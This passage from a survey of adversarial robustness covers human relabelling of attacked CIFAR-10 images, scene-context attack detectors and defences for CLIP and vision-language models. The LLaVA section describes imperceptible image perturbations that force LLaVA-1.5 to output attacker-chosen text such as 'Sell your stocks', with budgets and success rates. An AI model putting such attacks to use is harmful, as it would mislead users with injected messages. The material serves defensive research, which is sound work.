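Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and the unaltered originals in their own time, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The language model GPT-4 was a fourth judge for the attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. About 39% of these were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

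Invalid images lower the highest score one can reasonably expect on a benchmark. If 10 out of 100 attacked images no longer fit their labels, a classifier that labels images as people do will score about 90%, apart from lucky guesses. A network that scores 73.7% has then reached about 82% of that score (73.7 / 90) and is about 16 points below it, rather than 26 points below 100%. To score 95%, a classifier would have to give at least five images a label that no longer fits. If those images are deceptive, the benchmark rewards invariance errors.

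The 90% figure comes from people's answers. On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images, or roughly 1,675. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also correctly label the 7,371 attacked images the network got right. The total is 9,046 correct labels out of 10,000, or 90.46%, close to the level where the scaling laws predict robust accuracy will stop rising.

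That assumption overstates people's accuracy, since they would probably get some of the 7,371 wrong. But the attack did not cause all of their errors. People's accuracy on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images was about 25% higher, so they still mislabelled more than a tenth of them. They would therefore probably have made about a third of their errors on the attacked images without the attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that some are hard to recognise even when unaltered.

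Counting only the invalid images gives a slightly higher ceiling of 92.7%. When the researchers removed these images from the test, the network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The network's score had to rise because it had misclassified every removed image. The shortened test could be unfair to other networks, which may have correctly classified attacked versions of some of the removed photographs.

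The ceiling also depends on which network the attack targets. An ordinary network scores 0% on images that people can usually still recognise, so its ceiling is nearly 100%. An attack on a more robust network may need more visible changes, which could make more images invalid and lower the ceiling. The 90.46% figure is therefore a rough guide for one network, based on three people who already knew the dataset, rather than a fixed property of CIFAR-10.

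Invalid images can affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks like something between a horse and a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. A network trained on this picture still learns to answer "horse".

### Choosing which human judgement to use

People's answers depend on how long they look and what they are asked, so a benchmark has to specify whose judgement counts and under what conditions. Elsayed and colleagues used the label that people give the unaltered picture, and assumed that their changes were too small to alter the true class. In one example, people who briefly saw an altered picture of a spider often took it for a snake, but most people who could look for longer still recognised the spider. The judgement people make when they have time is the natural standard here. The researchers note that if an attack also fooled people with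 unlimited time, a better standard than human labelling would be needed.

Another way to choose the correct label is by what was in front of the camera. If someone alters a photograph of a horse until everyone sees a dog, a system that has to identify the original animal should still answer "horse", while one that describes pictures to blind users should answer "dog". The usual benchmarks don't distinguish between these tasks, because they are based on the assumption that both have the same answer.

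Two studies ask people whether they can see that an image has been altered. *SCOOTER* (2025) has participants rate their confidence that an image is modified on a five-point scale, and includes checks for inattentive answers. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses changes from 1/255 to 8/255, and shows participants 8/255 as an example of a highly altered image. Such ratings don't show whether the label still fits. A person may notice odd grain in a picture labeled "horse" and still see a horse, or may notice nothing odd in a picture labeled "horse" that now looks like an ordinary dog.

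*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, another 2025 study, checks more directly for ambiguous images. Before the main experiments on artificial digits, people judge whether each picture shows a digit, and the researchers remove any pictures that don't. A similar check could remove ambiguous photographs from a benchmark, but it would miss deceptive ones.

### Where robust networks and people still disagree

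Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks classify images much as people do, as the success of Gaziv and colleagues' attacks might suggest. They used images on which robust networks disagree. To make these, they chose two networks and two classes, such as lion and race car, and adjusted the input to an image generator until each network favoured a different class. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

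On images designed so that two networks would classify them differently, the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice a person made matched exactly one of the two networks. But a single network that classified images as people do could have scored about 86%, which is roughly how often the majority vote of other participants matched a person's choice.

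The researchers also tested 17 robust networks that were not used to make the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were chosen because similar networks disagreed about them, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

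These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A network can share enough features with people for its attacks to influence them, yet draw the boundaries between classes in different places than people do. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to the training images, and the generated pictures may not be close to any of them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* describes similarly mixed evidence from earlier work. People find it easier to recognise artificial images that robust networks treat like a given photograph, but robust networks still make different errors from people.

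Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the opposite attack, which greatly changes an image without changing the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the changes had a Euclidean length of up to about 16, nine times what the usual budget allows. The attacked network still gave every image its original label, but a separately trained network did so for only 48.5%. In a pilot study, five people also did worse than the attacked network, though the group was too small to show by how much.

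Adversarial training did not prevent this attack. Many of the altered pictures look like coloured noise, so no label fits and the classifier should refuse to answer. Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the highest label probability is too low, would not produce a refusal here because the network gives the original label a probability close to 1.

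## Whether scenes and language protect an image classifier

An attacker can make a network highly confident of a wrong label, so the network's own probabilities won't always reveal the attack, but the rest of the picture might. Street crossings often have stop signs and seldom have speed limit signs, so the label "speed limit" is suspect for a sign next to a zebra crossing and a stop line.

### Checking an object against its surroundings

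Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a check of this kind for Faster R-CNN, an object detector. A detector finds the objects in a picture and labels each one. Faster R-CNN first proposes many rectangular regions that may contain an object and then classifies each region. The check, which the researchers call SCEME, models how a region relates to other regions of the same object, to other objects, to the background and to the scene as a whole. It works as follows:

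1. A network describes each region with a list of numbers, then updates the list using the other regions and the whole scene. The region's context profile consists of the original list and the numbers that controlled the update.
2. For each label, an auto-encoder learns to compress and reconstruct the profiles of regions with that label in unaltered pictures.
3. In a new picture, the program passes each region's profile to the auto-encoder for the label that the detector chose. If the detector has called a stop sign a speed limit sign, the speed limit auto-encoder should reconstruct the profile badly.
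4. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, the program flags the region.

Li and colleagues tested attacks that made the detector mislabel an object, overlook it or report one that wasn't there. They made each attack both with small pixel changes and with simulated stickers. The table gives results for pixel changes on COCO, an image collection with an average of 7.7 objects per picture. The score, AUC, is the probability that the check rates an attacked region as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5.

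| Check | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeeze (ignores the scene) | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.578 |
| Which objects occur together | 0.605 | not possible | not possible |
| SCEME, original region numbers only | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.810 |
| SCEME, full profile | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.886 |

Feature Squeeze compares the network's output on a picture with its output on a smoothed copy that has fewer colours. SCEME does much better, but the third row shows that most of its lead comes from the original region numbers. These mainly describe what the region looks like, although they also reflect some of the surroundings. Adding the explicit context raised the scores by only 0.01 to 0.08, and a simpler check that used only the combination of objects did little better than guessing. The surroundings therefore help, but SCEME's high scores don't measure how much.

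Explicit context helped SCEME more when false alarms had to be rare. The researchers altered 1,000 stop signs so that the detector mislabelled every one. When the threshold wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaltered regions, SCEME caught 54% of the altered signs with context and 33% without it. When the threshold wrongly flagged 1%, SCEME caught 74% with context and 64% without it.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high, because it applies to each region and a detector can propose hundreds of regions per picture. With 300 regions and independent errors, about 26% of unaltered pictures would contain at least one false alarm. An attack on one object can also cause a false alarm on another nearby. In one picture, the detector mislabelled an altered horse, and SCEME wrongly flagged the person next to it.

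### Describing a scene in words

SCEME depends on the inner workings of Faster R-CNN. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a check that uses only a detector's output, so it works with other detectors too. The check divides the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and turns each object into a "word" combining its label and its grid cell. COCO's 80 labels give 720 possible words. A version of the language network BERT learns which words go together from the correct labels of ordinary pictures.

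To check a new picture, the program hides one object at a time and has the network predict it from the others. The object's score is the probability the network gives to the label that the detector reported. The picture's score is the lowest of its objects' scores, and a low score suggests an attack.

Suppose a picture shows a traffic light, a car and a bus. With the bus hidden, the network gives the missing object a probability of 0.3 of being a bus, 0.4 of being another car and 0.001 of being a boat. If an attack changes the bus's label to "boat", the low probability reveals the attack. But changing the label to "car" raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.4, so the altered scene looks more normal than the real one. Yin and colleagues found that their check missed changes such as bus to car.

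On COCO with Faster R-CNN, the check had an AUC of 0.84 for wrong labels and 0.85 for invented objects, but only 0.55 for hidden ones, because a street with seven objects looks as plausible as one with eight. SCEME handles hidden objects better because it can still examine the region that the detector classified as background.

Yin and colleagues argue that attacks that fit the scene are likely to do less harm, since a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car will still avoid it. This is reasonable for a bus and a car, but an attack that hides a pedestrian in a busy street also leaves a plausible scene, and it could be fatal.

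### Pictures with one object

If a picture contains only one object, hiding it leaves this check with no other objects to predict it from. The network can then use only how common each label is in that part of a picture, which would make every rare object look suspicious. Yin and colleagues therefore left out pictures with a single object. With only one object, SCEME can still compare overlapping regions of the object with each other and with the background, but it can't use relationships between objects.

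In most of Li and colleagues' tests, detection stayed level or got worse as the number of objects in a picture first rose, then improved as it rose further. They suggest this happens because objects in fuller pictures are smaller, which weakens the comparison between regions of the same object before the relationships between objects can make up for it.

Scene checks are of limited use for the classifiers in the earlier sections. A CIFAR-10 photograph shows one animal or vehicle, often filling most of the frame, so there is no second object to check the label against.

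### Attacks that fit the scene, and scenes that mislead

The attacks in both experiments targeted one object at a time and were not designed to keep the scene plausible. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that is designed to do this. It alters several objects at once, using a record of which objects occur together to make the false labels fit each other. An attacker who wants a bus labelled as a boat could, for example, also change the labels of the cars around it. Against detectors that use context, this attack succeeded significantly more often than one that ignored the scene. Cai and colleagues still recommend context checks as a defence against simple attacks.

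Context can also cause errors when nobody has computed an attack. In *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2018), researchers cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into a living room. A strong detector missed the elephant in many positions. Adding the elephant also made the detector stop detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and label a chair as a couch.

The detector may have missed the elephant because elephants are unlikely in living rooms, or because a pasted object can have unnatural edges and lighting. A newer paper, *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025), suggests that position matters too. It used an image generator to add objects to photographs of roads, and the detector's misses depended more on where an object was than on what it was. When the researchers placed only robots, at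 random points on a street, the misses clustered in areas that differed from scene to scene.

A context check cannot distinguish a false label from a true but surprising one. It would flag the label "elephant" in a motorway scene whether or not the elephant was real, and a driver most needs to know about a real one.

Expectations influence a model most when the image is poor. *EyeQ* (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could identify a person's surroundings from their reflection in the person's eye. In 50 trials in a kitchen, the model reported a monitor 86% of the time and a desk 82%. It may have relied on what usually surrounds people who use computers or phones, much as a text-reading model replaces a blurred word with a common one.

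### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

An image classifier can use language more directly, by replacing its fixed list of labels with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for images and text. Training on 400 million images with accompanying text made the embeddings of a matching image and text more similar to each other than to those of other images and texts.

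To classify a picture, a program writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each label and picks the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. The measure is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the picture's is (3, 4), the cat sentence's is (1, 0) and the dog sentence's is (0, 1). The picture has a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6 to the cat sentence and 4/5 = 0.8 to the dog sentence, so the classifier answers "dog". A picture embedding of (6, 8) would give the same result, because similarity depends only on the embeddings' directions.

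A user can add a label to CLIP by writing another sentence, without retraining the model. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports 74.9% accuracy on ImageNet for one version of CLIP, which had no special training for ImageNet's classes. Many vision-language models also use CLIP's image encoder.

### Different pictures with nearly the same embedding

CLIP is trained to match pictures with their text. If captions seldom mention which way a dog faces, this training does little to make the encoder record it. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong and colleagues, 2024) looks for such gaps by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. It collects pairs of photographs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and calls them CLIP-blind pairs. Unlike the near-identical pairs discussed so far, these are nearly identical only in CLIP's encoding,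 and people can easily see the difference.

For 150 of the pairs, the researchers wrote a simple question about the difference, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?", and asked it separately for each picture. In this test, called MMVP, a model scored a point only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing between two options would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of the pairs if their errors were independent. GPT-4V and Gemini, the leading commercial models in late 2023, scored above 25%, but GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points below people. All the other models scored below 25%.

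A model that gives the same answer to both pictures in every pair gets half of the questions right but none of the pairs, which is worse than guessing would do on pairs. It makes an invariance error on every pair.

Larger versions of CLIP did not solve the problem. Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-style models on matching pictures with short descriptions. The best model matched 39.3% of the pairs. A model with about 5 billion parameters, roughly twelve times as many as the original CLIP, matched 33.3%. Scale clearly helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and the state of an object. Each kind had 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by almost 7 percentage points.

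Such models fail less often in ordinary use than on this test, because it uses only pairs of photographs that CLIP encodes alike, which are much harder to tell apart than random pairs. The test does show that a model can do well on ImageNet and still lack some simple visual knowledge.

### What a language model can recover from the encoder

Suppose an encoder produced exactly the same numbers for a dog facing left and a dog facing right. The language model would then receive identical inputs with the same question, so it would answer "left" with the same probability q both times. The probability that both answers are right is

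q × (1 − q)

which is at most 0.25, when q is 0.5. A larger language model or a longer chain of reasoning can't raise this limit, because nothing in its input depends on the direction of the dog. The language model can make a better guess if one direction is more common, but this helps with one picture of the pair and hurts with the other.

The embeddings of CLIP-blind pairs are similar but not identical. A cosine similarity of 0.95 still leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between them. CLIP's image encoder also produces a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, in addition to the embedding of the whole picture that CLIP compares with text. Most language models that use the encoder receive more than that single embedding. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses the lists for all 576 patches.

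*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tests whether the patches preserve what CLIP misses. It compares CLIP with three vision-language models that use CLIP's image encoder with its weights unchanged. One test is MMVP, reworded as captions. Another, What'sUp, uses pictures that differ only in the position of an object, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. The table gives the share of pairs that each model got right.

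| Model | MMVP | Left or right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.0% | 93.2% |
| Phi-3-V-3.8B | 30.7% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA-3-V-8B | 50.0% | 96.1% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

On the left-or-right test, CLIP got 49.0% of the individual pictures right but hardly any pairs, so it nearly always chose the same caption for both pictures. The encoder's output must still have contained the information, because LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2% of the pairs right with the same encoder. LLaVA-1.5's 36.0% on MMVP is above the limit for a model with no information about the difference. Tong and colleagues had found that LLaVA-1.5 scored below 25%, but Li, Koh and Du used captions instead of questions and measured the model's probability of answering "Yes" to each one.

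The patches were essential. When the researchers retrained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with only the list for the whole picture, its score on the left-or-right pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. A stronger text encoder did not help, and neither did fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's training data, even with captions that differed only in words such as "left" and "right".

A poor result from CLIP therefore doesn't prove that its encoder has discarded a detail. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) supports this by showing that LLaVA, when trained on more data, answered more of the questions on which CLIP had matched the chart with the wrong text. But even the best MMVP result in the table is far below the human level. The remaining errors could come from details that the encoder lost or that the language model failed to use. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research that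 attributes some failures to the language model.

### Newer models on similar tests

Scores on tests of visual weaknesses have risen quickly. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) divides its tasks into three groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60% on these groups, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%.

Accuracy on counting, one of the nine kinds of difference in MMVP, now varies widely between models. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), which tested models on scientific figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 89.2% of the counting questions correctly, GPT-5.2 76.1%, and the small model Phi-4 only 13.0%. The test uses different pictures from MMVP, so the scores don't show how these models would do on CLIP-blind pairs.

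A high score on a familiar picture may also reflect memory. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on classic visual illusions and altered versions of them. In one well-known illusion, two equally long lines appear to differ in length. Lengthening one line makes "equal" the wrong answer, yet many models kept their original answer after changes of this kind. The researchers attribute this partly to language priors and partly to how the models represent images. They suggest training on pairs of pictures in which a visual change reverses the answer.

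### Attacks on the image encoder

CLIP is as easy to attack as an ordinary classifier. The attacker uses the gradient through the image encoder to alter the picture so that its embedding moves towards that of a wrong sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues found that changes of at most 2/255 per pixel value reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 0%. On 13 other datasets, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 0%.

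The language model behind an encoder doesn't stop such attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs to make LLaVA-1.5 output text they chose, such as "Sell your stocks" followed by a claim that the markets were crashing. They tried six target texts on 25 photographs each, and the attack produced the exact text all 150 times with changes of at most 2/255, which people can't see. The attack took 10,000 steps per picture and was much less successful with 500, so a quick test would have made the model look safer than it is.

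Changing the language model gave little protection either. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same CLIP encoder but different language models. Pictures altered to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions lowered LLaVA's caption score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, from about 115 to 25.5. Any model built on a popular encoder has that encoder's weaknesses, and an attacker can prepare pictures without access to the final model.

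### Adversarial training for the image encoder

One defence is to fine-tune the encoder with adversarial training. An earlier method, TeCoA, does this with ImageNet's labels and the same worst-case objective used for ordinary classifiers. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that TeCoA adjusts the encoder to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and can distort the embeddings of everything else. They also note that TeCoA relies on cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so it controls only the direction, while models such as LLaVA use both.

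Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. For each picture x, it minimises

the maximum over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, z is any version of x within the budget, and the double bars mean Euclidean length. The new encoder learns to give every altered version the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered picture. LLaVA can use the new encoder without retraining because ordinary pictures get nearly the same embeddings as before. Fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

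The next table gives average accuracy on the 13 collections other than ImageNet. The number after each method is the training budget.

| Image encoder | Unaltered | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

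FARE's main advantage is its higher clean accuracy, about 7 points above TeCoA's at either budget. That is still 6 or 12 points below the original CLIP's, depending on the budget. The loss varies by type of image. With the larger budget, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images, but only from 93.2% to 87.1% on photographs of pets.

FARE's small lead at 4/255 comes from one dataset of medical images with two classes. FARE is about 50% accurate on that dataset with or without an attack, which a program could achieve by always giving the same answer. Without that dataset, both methods average about 31%.

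The robust encoders protected LLaVA well against attacks that aimed for an exact text. None of the 150 attempts succeeded at 2/255, and at 4/255 none succeeded against the encoders trained at that budget. The encoders gave less protection against attacks that aimed for any wrong answer, which is an easier goal. On a standard set of questions about pictures, LLaVA scored 74.5% with the original encoder and 68.3% with FARE at 4/255. Attacks at 4/255 reduced these scores to 0% and 30.5%.

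Robust encoders also made LLaVA worse at judging whether an object was in an ordinary picture. With FARE at 4/255, its F1 score on this task fell from 84.5 to 76.3. A FARE encoder is trained to reproduce CLIP's own embeddings, so training does not push the encoder to separate pictures that CLIP encodes alike. FARE therefore reduces sensitivity errors but not the invariance errors on CLIP-blind pairs.

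A later method, in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), brings language back into the fine-tuning to address the limits of both approaches.

### Adversarial training for the text encoder

CLIP compares a picture with text, so an attacker can also alter the text. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind FARE to the text encoder. They trained a new encoder to give a sentence with one changed character the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered sentence.

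Characters can't be changed in small steps along a gradient, so the training attack, LEAF, tests a limited number of changes. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions, picks the position where the space shifts the embedding most, then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. Attacking 128 sentences takes about 3 seconds, while an earlier method of similar strength takes 15 seconds or more.

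Changing one character can change a sentence's meaning, as when "a photo of a cat" becomes "a photo of a car". An encoder that learned to ignore this change would confuse cats with cars, just as the robust digit networks ignored strokes that turned one digit into another. The researchers therefore barred the attack used in training from making edits that created new English words. In one comparison, training without this rule lowered CLIP's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with the rule lowered it much less.

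The table shows the results for the standard large version of CLIP. The picture attack can change each pixel value by 2/255, and the text attack can change one character in a news item that the program has to sort by topic.

| Robust encoders | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | News, unaltered | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
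| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each encoder protects only its own kind of input. Using both lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures by 3.8 points compared with the original CLIP, but raises accuracy under attack by 46 points for pictures and 18.5 points for news text. The text attack in this test could create new English words, so some of the remaining errors may involve a real change of meaning.

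The robust text encoder also helps with image search. When an attacker changed two characters in a query, the share of searches that put the right picture first fell from 49.1% to 30.7% with the original encoders, but only from 48.7% to 40.2% with the robust ones.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that alter a picture and its text together. Someone who posts a picture online often writes the caption too, and could alter both so that the changes reinforce each other.
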